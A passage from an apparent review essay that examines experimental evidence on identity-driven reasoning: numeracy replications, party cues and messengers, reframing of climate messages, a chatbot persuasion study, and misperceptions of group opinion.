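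Each participant gave an opinion on one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. They then took a nine-question numeracy test and read a table with the same four numbers as the original experiment. The table compared cities that had adopted a policy with cities that hadn't, and the researchers decided at random which conclusion the numbers supported.

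People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer was concordant with their political identity (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 13.5), so this bias is unlikely to be a fluke. More numerate people were more accurate, but about as biased as everyone else. On Kahan's account, numeracy should have helped mainly with concordant tables, but its estimated effect was 0.111 for concordant tables and 0.110 for discordant ones.

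The results for gun control, the original topic, tended in the opposite direction from Kahan's. The less numerate half of the participants were 19 points more accurate with concordant tables than with discordant ones, while the more numerate half were only 2 points more accurate. This difference wasn't statistically significant, and fewer than 500 people saw each topic, so the results don't establish that numeracy protects people from bias about guns. Taxation was the only topic with a pattern like Kahan's, and that wasn't significant either.

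Stagnaro and his co-authors also asked participants what they already believed about the policy's effects, since prior beliefs could produce the same bias. After the researchers controlled for these beliefs, political identity still made a difference of 8.1 points. Agreement with a person's prior belief made a separate difference of 6.1 points. The experiment is therefore evidence against Kahan's claim about numeracy, but it gives some support to his broader idea that identity affects how people read evidence.

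This is the strongest single test of the numeracy claim, and together with the other failures it makes a general effect unlikely. But it can't rule out that numerate Americans were more biased about guns in 2013. Yu and Opfer suggest that the result depends on how closely opinions about guns follow party, which can change over time. In their sample, the correlation between political outlook and belief that gun control increases crime was only 0.24.

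### Prior beliefs and numeracy

Yu and Opfer did find something like the original effect when they replaced party with people's own attitudes. More numerate people did better with tables that agreed with what they already thought about gun control. The same was true of tables about skin cream, a topic with no party line. Yu and Opfer suggest that more numerate people may just be overconfident in general.

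The evidence for this explanation is weak. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and their participants were volunteers from Mechanical Turk, more than half of them Democrats. On average, participants read the gun table correctly 50% of the time when it agreed with their attitude and 52% when it didn't, so there was no overall bias of this kind to explain. Stagnaro and his colleagues looked for the same effect of prior beliefs in their better sample and didn't find it.

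### Making the numbers easier

When Baker and her colleagues used simpler numbers, people got more answers right, but the bias barely shrank. It should have shrunk more if people fall back on their politics because the table is hard to read.

Yu and Opfer replaced the table with two lines of equal length, one for each group, coloured to show what share of the group had each outcome. Accuracy was 56% with the lines and 43% with the table. However, the lines helped as much with skin cream as with guns and did not reduce political bias.

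Gustafsson and colleagues had more success with percentages. In two experiments in the United Kingdom, they gave participants a table showing whether support for Islamic extremism rose or fell in German towns that relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. They compared people with high and low scores for right-wing authoritarianism, a scale that measures support for strict authority and traditional morals. Everyone answered the same problem twice, with some help the second time.

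In the first experiment, the help was a written explanation of the calculation, including the resulting percentages. Accuracy rose from 53% to 63%, but the bias fell only slightly. The researchers suspect that many people didn't read the explanation carefully. In the second experiment, they put the percentages in the table itself.

| Participants and correct answer | Right without percentages | Right with percentages |
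|---|---|---|
| High authoritarianism, extremism rose | 64% | 64% |
| High authoritarianism, extremism fell | 31% | 62% |
| Low authoritarianism, extremism rose | 47% | 74% |
| Low authoritarianism, extremism fell | 66% | 87% |

The gap between welcome and unwelcome answers fell from 33 points to 2 among people with high scores, and from 19 points to 13 among people with low scores. Each row includes only about 40 people. The experiment also had no comparison group that saw the plain table twice, so some of the improvement may come from having a second try.

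Numerate people were no more biased than others in either experiment, but politics affected their performance. In the second experiment, across both attempts, they got 85% of the skin cream problems right and 75% of the prayer room problems. People with low numeracy did about equally badly on both. A political topic can evidently stop people from using a skill they have, even when it doesn't make them more biased than others.

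### Where the motivation comes in

Even if the original result had replicated, it might not have shown what Kahan thought it did. In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) reconstruct the process that is supposed to produce the numeracy effect and find "plenty of motivation to reason, but no motivated reasoning". They conclude that the effect supports identity-protective cognition less than Kahan claims.

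The numerate Democrat in Kahan's explanation shows why someone might say this. When she dislikes the quick answer, she does the calculation and gets it right. When she likes the quick answer, she skips the calculation and misunderstands what the study found. Her politics influences how long she thinks, but she never twists a calculation to suit her side. Unlike the Democrat, Beth, whose friends opposed the handgun ban, understood the study she read but gave it too little weight.

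Kahan could answer that the result is the same. Someone who checks only unwelcome evidence will accept too much welcome evidence, and Kunda's theory allows for people's goals to affect which methods of reasoning they use. But people with no group to please also normally check a surprising answer more carefully than an expected one. An accountant who finds that a company's profits have tripled overnight will recheck the figures, but probably wouldn't if profits had risen by 2%.

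The two kinds of mistake also call for different remedies. If people stop thinking too early, putting the percentages in the table should help, as it seems to have done in Gustafsson's second experiment. If they are determined to protect a belief, they could read the percentages correctly and still find another reason to reject the study. Gustafsson and his colleagues asked people only what the table showed, so we can't tell from their experiment how many would have believed the study.

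## Endorsements from one's own party and messengers from one's own side

A voter who hears that her party supports a carbon tax may view the tax more favorably for two reasons, only the second of which involves identity protection. First, she may be using the party as a shortcut. Its politicians mostly share her values and know more about tax than she does, so their support is some evidence that she would like the policy if she studied it. Second, their support shows her what a loyal member is expected to think, and she may go along with it to stay in good standing.

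In political science, a party cue is information about which party or politician backs a position. Most experiments with party cues measure support for a policy, which depends on values as well as factual beliefs. For example, a cue could change a voter's mind about a carbon tax without changing her beliefs about what is warming the planet.

### Welfare policies with the parties switched

In the first of Cohen's four experiments, students with strong political views read a newspaper-style article about an invented welfare policy. The generous version of the policy paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with food stamps, housing and full medical insurance. The harsh version paid $250 a month for a year and a half, with few extras. Hardly any real American programme was as generous as the first or as harsh as the second. The article also said either that 95%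 of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the policy, or the reverse. The table shows the students' average support on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Policy and main supporters | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh, Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals preferred a harsh welfare policy backed by Democrats to a generous one backed by Republicans, and conservatives liked the generous policy best of all when Republicans backed it. Without a party cue, liberal students preferred the generous policy, 4.75 to 3.31, so they could tell the policies apart. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as much as the others did. The groups were small, averaging about nine students, but later experiments in the series gave similar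 results.

Cohen also checked whether the cue made people read carelessly. Conservatives who knew the parties' positions said they had read the article just as closely as those who didn't, and they remembered about as many details. This suggests that they didn't stop reading when they saw the party's name, though they may still have treated the party's judgment as evidence alongside what they read.

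The last experiment comes closest to testing factual belief. Liberal students read about a job training programme, and some of them learned that Democrats opposed it. The students then wrote editorials that they thought would go to a policy institute. Of those who learned of the opposition, 54% described mostly stingy features, such as menial work, compared with 16% of those who saw no cue. The cue changed what they thought the programme would do. But the article left the quality of the jobs vague, so a reader might reasonably guess that Democrats had found something wrong with them.

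The students didn't think party lawmakers had influenced their own opinions much. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated that influence at 3.4, compared with 5.2 for other Democrats and 5.6 for Republicans.

### Climate policies from either party

*Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) describes a similar test, run in 2014 with a national panel of 1,056 adults. Participants read about one of two ways to put a price on carbon emissions. These were cap-and-trade, which limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits, and a carbon tax offset by cuts to other taxes. Democrats have usually championed cap-and-trade, while the offset carbon tax is popular with some conservative thinkers. The researchers randomly varied which party had supposedly proposed the policy and which had opposed it.

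On a scale from −3 to 3, Democrats' average support was 1.45 when Democrats proposed the policy and 0.85 when Republicans did. Republicans' support was 0.67 for a Republican proposal and −0.07 for a Democratic one. The effect was about the same for both policies.

The party cue moved opinion by 0.6 to 0.7 points, compared with 2.3 to 2.8 points in Cohen's first experiment, which also used a seven-point scale. Cohen had picked students with firm views, and ordinary partisans probably care less. The cue weakened support for the Republican proposals among Democrats in the panel, but on average they still favoured them. The cue had a larger effect than the choice between cap-and-trade and a tax, which changed support by only 0.33 points, but those two policies have much the same purpose.

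Van Boven and colleagues asked participants about climate change before showing them a policy, so their experiment can't show whether a party cue changes beliefs about the climate. It does show that people can believe in climate change without supporting a policy to address it. In the panel, 70% of Republicans believed in climate change, as measured by their average agreement with four statements. Persuading more Republicans of the science would not necessarily win their support for a Democratic bill.

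The researchers also interviewed four former members of Congress, and two of the Republicans between them described something like each route. Mickey Edwards thought people would feel freer to support climate policy if they knew others in their party did, because "nobody wants to be an outlier". Bob Inglis, whom the researchers also quote from 2015, had dismissed climate change during his first six years in Congress without looking into the science, because he knew Al Gore, a Democrat, was for it.

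### Following one's own side or rejecting the other

Inglis was reacting against the other party, which is different from following his own. Cohen's first experiment and the carbon-pricing experiment can't separate the two, because participants learned where both parties stood. A Republican who liked a policy might have been following Republicans or reacting against Democrats.

Two later experiments separated these influences by mentioning only one group at a time. Participants read that about a quarter or about three-quarters of one group, either liberals or conservatives, found a policy acceptable. For a liberal participant, liberals were the in-group (the group she identifies with) and conservatives were the out-group.

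The first experiment, with 268 Americans, included a plan to raise the price of environmentally unfriendly energy by 10%. Strong liberals rated the plan 0.89 points more acceptable on a seven-point scale after reading that conservatives supported it than after reading that liberals did. Strong conservatives found it more acceptable after reading that either group supported it than after reading about neither group.

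In the second experiment, with 660 people, strong conservatives rated a ban on new oil pipelines 1.13 points less acceptable on a nine-point scale when its supporters were liberals rather than conservatives. Strong liberals again rated the ban more acceptable when its supporters were conservatives, but that difference could be due to chance.

Liberals did not respond most to other liberals, although they should have if people simply adopted their own side's position. A liberal already expects liberals to favour higher fossil fuel prices, and so learns more from hearing that some conservatives agree. This fits the shortcut route better than the loyalty route. Cohen's students had shown a hint of the same pattern, giving higher ratings to policies that went against their supporters' usual leanings. *Updating amidst Disagreement* likewise reports from its experiments on partisan cues that people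 who know their own party's view still take the other party's position into account.

The evidence from the two experiments is patchy, though. Only about 80 conservatives took part in the first. Across both experiments, the group supporting a policy made a difference for just two of the five policies. The supporters were also ordinary liberals and conservatives, who may have less influence than party leaders.

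### Republicans who correct Republicans

A 2018 experiment with 1,338 Mechanical Turk participants tested how a messenger's party affects factual beliefs. Everyone read an article in which James Inhofe, a Republican senator, denied that human emissions cause global warming. Some participants read only that, while others also read a correction from scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians. The three corrections cited the same findings and contained the same quotation about deferring to the experts, so only the messenger differed.

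Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that scientists have reached a consensus on warming and that human activity is the main cause of climate change. The Republican correction was the most likely to persuade people of both claims, though its effect depended on the participant's party.

In an earlier pilot study, Republicans who read only a denial, this time from Senator Mitch McConnell, averaged 6.4 out of 10 on whether there is evidence of climate change. The average was 6.5 for those who also read a correction from Democrats, 7.2 with one from a scientific panel and 7.6 with one from Republicans. On human causes, the average was 5.4 with the denial alone and 6.2 with the Republican correction, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 50 or 60 Republicans read each version, and the wording of the corrections varied.

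It is tempting to conclude that a Republican messenger makes the science safe for a Republican to believe. But a messenger who speaks against their party's usual line is also better evidence. Suppose Ray thinks there is a 25% chance that humans are the main cause of warming, and has no friends who care either way. He assumes that a Democratic senator would blame humans with a probability of 95% if it were true and 80% if it were false. For a Republican senator, he puts these figures at 30% and 5%. The likelihood ratios are

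Democrat: 0.95/0.80 ≈ 1.19

Republican: 0.30/0.05 = 6

Ray starts with odds of 1 to 3, or 25%. Hearing the Democrat raises his estimate to about 28%, while hearing the Republican raises it to about 67%. He is just giving more weight to the more surprising witness, though he would look like someone who listens only to his own side.

A messenger from the audience's own side who takes an unexpected position may persuade because of shared identity or because the position is surprising. To separate the two explanations, researchers could use a messenger who shares the audience's identity but takes an expected position, or an outsider who speaks against their own interest.

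### Advertisements in two congressional districts

People online can scroll past messages that they would read in a survey experiment, so Goldberg and colleagues (2021) tested real advertisements in *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising*. According to The Journalist's Resource, the researchers ran videos for a month in summer 2019 in two competitive congressional districts, near St Louis and Atlanta. The speakers included Katharine Hayhoe, an evangelical Christian academic; Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general; and Inglis, who had by then changed his mind about the climate.

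The researchers randomly chose which zip codes would get the videos, then surveyed 1,600 people. Half of them lived in zip codes with the campaign, where people received about seven videos on average. The table shows how many Republicans held each belief.

| Belief about global warming | Without the campaign | With the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| It is happening | 33% | 40% |
| Humans are causing it | 19% | 29% |
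| It will harm future generations | 25% | 41% |

These are large differences for a month of advertising, but the survey included only 540 Republicans. If half of them lived in areas with the campaign, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, or more if people in the same zip code tend to think alike. The 7-point difference on whether warming is happening could therefore be due to chance, but the 16-point difference on future harm is much less likely to be.

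The experiment compared the videos with no videos, not with the same words from other speakers, so General Keys's argument about rising seas at military bases may have mattered as much as his military background. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*, the campaign targeted persuadable conservatives, who were neither alarmed about climate change nor dismissive of it. Nobody measured how long the effects lasted.

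A reanalysis by Harinen, Filipowicz and colleagues (2021), *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire*, suggested that the campaign had backfired for some people. They reproduced the 7-point difference among Republicans and then trained a model to predict who would respond best and worst. Belief that warming is happening was 45 points lower with the campaign than without it in the tenth of the sample with the worst predicted response, and 64 points higher in the tenth with the best.

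Both figures are probably far too large. The researchers built each simulated sample by drawing people with replacement, so one person could appear several times, before splitting it into training and test data. The model could therefore be tested on people whose data had also been used to train it. Their simpler analysis of the whole sample shows an effect of about −1 point among white respondents, which is essentially none, and about +22 points among Black respondents. If that pattern is real, it fits poorly with the idea that the videos worked because conservatives recognised the speakers as being on their own side.

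### Arguments against the party leader

If loyalty makes people reject evidence, an argument should lose force when their own party's leader takes the opposite side. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested this with 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. Some participants also learned that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the message.

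The leaders' positions changed people's attitudes, often by more than the messages did. But the messages worked just as well when the leader opposed them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an argument raises support for a policy by 4 points and a leader's opposition lowers it by 6. People who got both would end up 6 points lower if loyalty blocked the argument, but only 2 points lower if the two effects added together. Tappin and his colleagues found that the effects added together. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the data and confirmed the main results.

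In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, Rand concludes that people treat the cue and the argument as two separate pieces of evidence, as someone using the party as a shortcut would. Loyalty could still explain why the cue moved people, but it evidently didn't stop them from considering the argument. Participants saw the leaders' positions without the supporting arguments that partisan media would normally supply, so a real campaign might do more to weaken an opposing message. The experiment also measured attitudes to policies rather than beliefs about facts.

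More information can also weaken the cue. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a study by the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague in which people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about a policy. Encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference. The students Cohen studied followed their party even when they had detailed information, so the effect of information must depend on the people or the policy.

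The effect of a party's endorsement probably depends heavily on the issue. Cohen expected cues to have little effect where the moral meaning of an issue is already settled, as with abortion. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* points out that the best-known studies leave open whether a leader can move supporters on every issue, and cites research suggesting that cues sometimes have little impact. A party has a lot of room to shape opinion on a new welfare scheme, but less on climate change, where most partisans already know their leaders' positions.

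### Warning people about a chatbot's politics

Researchers can also keep the arguments much the same and change only what people believe about the source. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, did this with ChatGPT, which they instructed to talk 2,144 Americans out of a mistaken belief about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that the chatbot's training data favoured the other party. The strongest version added a photograph of the head of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

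After a short conversation with a chatbot, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale when people received no warning. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). A general warning that chatbots can be biased made no detectable difference, so people were responding to the suggestion that the chatbot favoured the other side.

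People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this looks like motivated reasoning, but people who have just learned that a source is slanted have good reason to question it. Two other results favour this second explanation. The warning had no greater effect on strong partisans, who should have the most identity to protect, and it had an effect whether or not the mistaken belief suited the person's party. Even after the strongest warning, 22% of people gave up the belief entirely, compared with 34% of those who saw no warning.

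## Reframing an issue in a group's own language

Campaigners who can't find a speaker from the audience's own side can still reframe the issue, presenting it in terms that suit what the audience already values. If reframing changes factual beliefs, that would support Kahan's theory, under which people should stop resisting a claim once it no longer threatens their group.

Researchers use the term "reframing" for at least four techniques. A campaigner who wants conservatives to support climate policy could change a word, calling a carbon tax a carbon offset. She could appeal to a different moral value, such as patriotism instead of compassion. She could propose a different remedy, such as nuclear power instead of limits on driving. Or she could tell the story of global warming with heroes whom conservatives admire.

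As with party cues, most researchers in this area have asked about concern, intentions or policy support, and few have asked whether people changed their minds about the facts.

### Changing a word

Republicans tend to dislike taxes more than Democrats do, so in 2010 a team of psychologists tested whether Republicans would pay the same charge under another name. Participants read about a programme that would fund carbon dioxide reduction by adding a charge to products that cause carbon emissions. They then chose between identical products with and without the charge, such as a return flight from New York to Los Angeles for $352 or $345. Some read that the charge was a carbon tax, and others that it was a carbon offset.

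The table shows how many people chose the more expensive product in the first two experiments, which had 245 and 337 participants.

| Party | First experiment, "offset" | First experiment, "tax" | Second experiment, "offset" | Second experiment, "tax" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 56% | 50% | 64% | 62% |
| Independents | 49% | 28% | 63% | 37% |
| Republicans | 53% | 13% | 58% | 26% |

Republicans were about as willing as Democrats to pay for an offset, but much less willing to pay a tax. In the first experiment, the two descriptions also gave slightly different reasons for the charge. In the second, only the word differed, and it still made a 32-point difference among Republicans. The numbers are rough, since only about 60 Republicans took part in the first experiment and nobody had to spend any money.

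The psychologists also asked people to list their thoughts as they chose. Republicans who saw the word "tax" tended to think first of reasons to buy the cheaper ticket, and the reasons people think of first tend to crowd out the rest. In a third experiment, the researchers told participants which side to start with. The differences between the parties disappeared when people had to start with the side they would normally have left until last. However, only 46% of Republicans managed to begin with reasons for paying the tax, and the main analysis left out people who hadn't followed the instructions. The Republicans who remained in the analysis may have been the ones who minded taxes least.

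A person can dislike taxes without worrying about what other Republicans think. The words "tax" and "offset" also differ somewhat in meaning, because governments collect taxes, while an offset is usually something a customer chooses to buy. The experiments measured which product people chose and how much they supported making the charge compulsory, and the label had a smaller effect on that support. They therefore don't show whether a label changes beliefs about the climate.

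Chu and Yang (2020), in *Their Economy and Our Health*, cite research by Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz in which conservatives took the threat more seriously when it was called "climate change" than when it was called "global warming". But the terms differ in meaning. A cold winter seems to be evidence against warming but not against change, so a conservative could respond to them differently even if neither threatened his group.

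### Changing the moral value

Moral reframing means arguing for a position from moral values the audience already holds. It draws on a theory that people judge right and wrong by at least five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals put more weight on care and fairness than conservatives do, and conservatives put more weight on the other three. Feinberg (2015) notes, for example, that conservatives react more strongly to breaches of traditional sexual morals, while liberals react more strongly to people who don't recycle.

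In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) suspected that environmentalists put off conservatives by arguing mainly in terms of care. Coders rated 232 newspaper opinion articles on the environment from 0 to 6 for how much they drew on each moral concern. Care scored highest, at 2.47, and purity lowest, at 1.24.

In another of their studies, 187 people read about a man's ordinary day and rated how moral he was on a six-point scale. Liberals gave him 4.54 if he recycled his water bottle after lunch and 3.59 if he threw it away. Among conservatives, what he did with the bottle made no significant difference.

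For the main experiment, Feinberg and Willer recruited 308 people through the classified advertising site Craigslist. Some read about the harm people do to nature, with pictures of tree stumps, a barren reef and cracked earth. Others read that the environment had become contaminated and that people should clean and purify it, with pictures of smog, dirty drinking water and a forest full of rubbish. A comparison group read a history of neckties. The table shows how many points higher conservatives scored after reading the purity text than after reading each of the other two.

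| Outcome among conservatives | Compared with the harm text | Compared with the necktie text |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-environmental attitudes | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Support for environmental laws | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Belief in global warming | 0.64 | 0.42 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the 0.29 for environmental laws. The purity text removed the gap between liberals and conservatives on attitudes and laws, and narrowed it on belief in global warming.

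The last row concerns a factual belief, since one of the statements was that humans are causing global warming. A forest full of rubbish is not evidence about what causes global warming, so conservatives can't have been responding to better evidence. The text may have made environmentalism feel like a cause that people like them could support. Or it may just have put them in a favourable mood towards anything environmental, so that they agreed with whatever statements came next.

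The "conservatives" in this analysis were also close to the political center. The sample leaned liberal, and Feinberg and Willer estimated results for someone one standard deviation to the right of its average. That person would score about 4.4 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), so the experiment provides little evidence about people who are firmly on the right.

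The purity and harm texts differed in subject as well as in moral language. Smog and dirty water are local and visible, while a dying reef is far from most readers. Conservatives may simply care more about pollution that could reach them. A better test would describe the same river twice, once as a victim that needs protection and once as something pure that people have defiled.

### Patriotism, and attempts to repeat these results

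Wolsko and colleagues (2016) tested a patriotic message that urged people to "take pride in the American tradition of performing one's civic duty". Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023) report in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?* that this message narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives more than a message about harm did. The study measured attitudes to climate change, intentions to conserve and donations to environmental protection, which are mostly matters of concern and action.

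Kim and colleagues describe mixed results from later work. In an unpublished, preregistered study, Crawford (2018) failed to replicate the main findings of one of Wolsko's experiments. Hurst and Stern (2020) tested a message that combined all five moral concerns with an appeal to economic liberty. It raised conservatives' support for moving away from fossil fuels, but there was little evidence that it made them more willing to act or more interested in learning about the subject. Çavdar (2021), however, found that a purity message narrowed the political gap in environmental attitudes in Turkey.

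Kim and colleagues' own experiment had 705 American participants. Some read one of three short messages, which asked them to protect nature out of loyalty to their country, respect for authority or concern for purity. The others read only the sentences common to all three messages, such as advice to recycle and drive less. All participants then rated on a seven-point scale how likely they were to do ten things, such as composting, and said whether they wanted more information about protecting the environment.

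None of the moral messages narrowed the political gap on either outcome. Without moral language, intentions were 0.15 points lower for each step to the right on a seven-point political scale. The purity message changed that slope by −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.08), widening the gap very slightly. The upper end of that interval would cut the gap by about half. The result for the loyalty message is less certain because its interval extends to 0.14, which would remove nearly all of the gap.

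These results cast doubt on moral reframing as a way to get conservatives to compost, but they don't directly contradict Feinberg and Willer's result on belief, because Kim and colleagues didn't ask about global warming. Their messages were also only a few sentences long, and they divided about 215 conservatives among four texts. They suspect that even the plain message had some conservative appeal, since it referred to protecting "the places we live in".

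The evidence for a related idea is no stronger. Baldwin and Lammers (2016) found that conservatives responded more to environmental messages about restoring the past than to messages about saving the future, but two later teams failed to replicate some of their findings.

More recent work on policy support is also discouraging. Engstrom and colleagues (2026) found that framing a climate policy to match voters' politics did not raise their support. A left-wing, green framing even lowered support among left-leaning voters compared with neutral wording, and right-leaning voters mostly didn't respond to the framing. The researchers suggest that the left-leaning voters may have reacted against the message, perhaps because they felt pressured. This is a problem for moral reframing, because these voters should have been the easiest to win over.

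### Changing the remedy

Campbell and Kay (2014) proposed that people sometimes doubt a problem because they dislike its solution, and called this solution aversion. In Chu and Yang's summary, conservatives doubt climate change because the usual remedies involve more regulation, which conflicts with their support for free markets. Conservatives are more likely to back climate policies that aim to protect the economy. Campbell and Kay point out that liberals also dismiss facts that don't suit them.

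Suppose a rancher reads an article about drought that ends by calling for a tax on beef. His neighbour reads the same article, except that it ends by calling for new reservoirs. If ranchers in general find the evidence about rainfall less convincing in the first version, their dislike of the tax has affected their judgment of a fact. An experiment like this could show that the proposed remedy affects what people believe, whereas asking them which policy they prefer could not.

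Solution aversion resembles Douglas and Wildavsky's idea that people overlook dangers when recognising them would undermine their way of life. It could also help explain why Republicans and Democrats disagree most about causes of gun violence that would justify restricting lawful ownership. But solution aversion doesn't depend on belonging to a group. The rancher might dislike the tax because it would cost him money, whatever his friends thought of it.

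The rancher could also have a sensible reason to doubt the article, because he may think that people who want to tax beef are inclined to exaggerate droughts. A homeowner would likewise be more suspicious of news that her roof is rotten if it came from a roofer who wanted to replace it. To rule this out, a researcher could have the same scientist present the rainfall data in both articles, without recommending anything, and have a separate writer propose the remedy.

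Even if people are more willing to accept a problem when they like the proposed remedy, campaigners can usefully offer only remedies that would work. For example, getting people to accept the evidence about drought would achieve little if they accepted it only alongside a plan for reservoirs that could never fill.

### Telling the story with different heroes

Scott Alexander's 2014 blog essay "Five Case Studies on Politicization" offers a reason why the story around a fact might matter. When Ebola became news in the United States that year, the political right called for travel bans and strict quarantines, while the left called these measures racist and an overreaction. In a passage quoted in the Substack post *Culture Shock // It's Too Late*, Alexander asks how both sides could have settled on a position, and on insults for anyone who disagreed, within a month. One of his answers is that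 each side has a grand narrative about the world and adopts positions that strengthen it.

If Alexander is right, a campaigner could try to fit global warming into a narrative that conservatives already like. In an invented example, Navy engineers notice the sea rising at their base, but officials in Washington ignore their reports, and a rival power takes the lead in new reactors and batteries. Farmers, inventors and veterans then work to help America catch up. The claims about carbon dioxide are the same as in the usual story, but soldiers and builders replace activists as the heroes, and complacent officials replace oil companies as the villains.

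A retelling like this only illustrates the idea. To test it, researchers would have to randomly assign people to this version or the usual one, then ask both groups what is warming the planet.

The COVID-19 pandemic casts doubt on whether a story can determine which side a group takes. In 2020 the left favoured restrictions and the right opposed them, roughly the reverse of their positions in 2014. *Culture Shock // It's Too Late* suggests that conservatives kept their narrative but shifted its emphasis from foreigners who bring disease to a government that takes away freedoms. The two outbreaks aren't closely comparable, because COVID-19 killed far more people and a different party held the presidency. Still, if the same narrative can justify both quarantine and opposition to it, conservatives could hear the story of the Navy engineers and conclude that the answer is higher sea walls and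 no change in emissions.

### Why frames lose their force

Advocates once had high hopes for framing. Nisbet (2009, quoted in McCright et al., 2016) argued that connecting climate change to the concerns of more Americans, and repeating the message through trusted sources, could produce the public engagement that policy needs.

Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, tested a modest form of reframing in two experiments with 1,664 Americans. Participants read a text that justified climate policy either by the usual argument, that it reduces the risks of climate change, or by its benefits for the economy, communities or health. The researchers measured support for climate policy and willingness to take action personally. No alternative reliably did better than the usual argument, even among people who doubted that climate change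 was serious.

The experiments compared arguments with each other, so they don't show that arguing for climate policy is useless. They also varied a policy's benefits, not the moral values behind it, which makes them only indirect evidence about moral reframing. Some other researchers have found effects, including Severson and Coleman, who reported that secular moral arguments raised support for climate policy overall but religious ones did not.

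Chu and Yang also tested whether the choice of subject matters. In 2017 they showed 854 people a one-minute animated video about how climate change affects either a tick-borne disease or the coffee industry, in either the United States or Indonesia. On average, neither the subject nor the country significantly changed how much risk people saw or which policies they supported. But liberals and conservatives differed more on policy when the video was about disease in Indonesia than when it was about disease in the United States.

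Chu and Yang recommend that campaigners talk to conservatives about damage to the American economy, but their data give this little support. Among people who saw a video set in the United States, the one about coffee produced lower support for climate policy than the one about disease, and this difference did not depend reliably on participants' politics. Only 247 of the participants were conservatives, too few to say much about how they respond to four videos.

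Bernauer and McGrath think that simple frames fail because people outside experiments hear many competing ones. Someone who reads that climate policy creates jobs has probably also heard that it destroys them. Chu and Yang cite work by McCright and colleagues in which a public health frame did worse against climate denial messages than economic or national security frames did. A frame that seems promising in an experiment without opposing messages can therefore disappoint in a campaign.

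Many people have also made up their minds before they enter the experiment. Bernauer and McGrath call such people "pre-treated", and expect framing to work best on those who know little about climate change or have weak opinions about it. Someone who knows the politics of an issue will recognise it when a campaigner reframes it. Mentioning the issue can even weaken support for a claim that people would otherwise accept. Petrovic, Madrigano and Zaval (2014) found that conservatives were less likely to agree that air pollution is harmful when a message referred to human-caused climate change.

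Zhou (2016) goes further and warns that any message conservatives disagree with may make them more sceptical. Bernauer and McGrath's estimates for sceptics were sometimes negative, but the negative results could be due to chance. Guess and Coppock found no backlash when people read unwelcome evidence about the death penalty. A frame that fails is more likely to leave sceptics' views unchanged than to make them more sceptical.

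The messenger may matter as well. Feinberg and Willer suggest that readers of their purity text may have taken its writer for a fellow conservative and responded partly to that. Readers could assume this because the text named no author. A known environmental group that suddenly started praising purity or national loyalty would find it harder to persuade its audience, who could suspect it of invoking values it doesn't hold for effect.

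People don't always listen to a speaker who shares their values, either. A crowd of supporters booed the Republican senator Lindsey Graham when he told them they ought to think about getting the COVID-19 vaccine, and he protested that he hadn't told them to get it.

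## Telling people what most of their group thinks

Party messengers and reframed messages both try to make a claim more welcome. A campaigner could also leave the claim as it is and tell people how many others in their group already accept it. If a Republican doubts climate change partly because she assumes that other Republicans do, an accurate poll showing that most of them don't might change her mind.

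Telling people what most of their group thinks would be a fairly direct test of Kahan's theory. If he is right, correcting people's beliefs about their group's views on climate change should tend to change their own views too, even though a poll of voters contains no data about the climate. But the correction can only have an effect if people had misjudged their group.

### Do people misjudge the majority?

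In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 Americans to estimate what percentage of the country was at least somewhat concerned about climate change, and what percentage supported each of four climate policies. They compared the guesses with Yale polls from the same year that had used the same survey company and policy descriptions. About 66% of Americans were concerned, but the average guess was 43%. Support for a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with the revenue used to fund tax breaks, was 67%, but the average guess was 37%.

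Between 79% and 88% of participants guessed too low, depending on the question. They guessed no more accurately about their own state than about the whole country. Republicans' guesses were 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats', which fits false consensus, the tendency to assume that other people share one's own view. People who followed conservative news also guessed lower than others with the same politics. But these differences were small compared with the error both parties made, so this looks like a clear case of pluralistic ignorance.

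However, people in this survey were guessing about the country as a whole, not their own party. A Republican could know exactly what other Republicans believe and still be wrong about the country. If she cares mainly about what Republicans think of her, that mistake may not affect what she believes.

In *Is information enough?*, Pompeo and Serdarevic (2021) recruited 2,319 Republicans through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They asked some of these participants how many of 100 Republicans in an earlier survey had agreed that climate change is happening. The average guess was 54, and the right answer was about 76.

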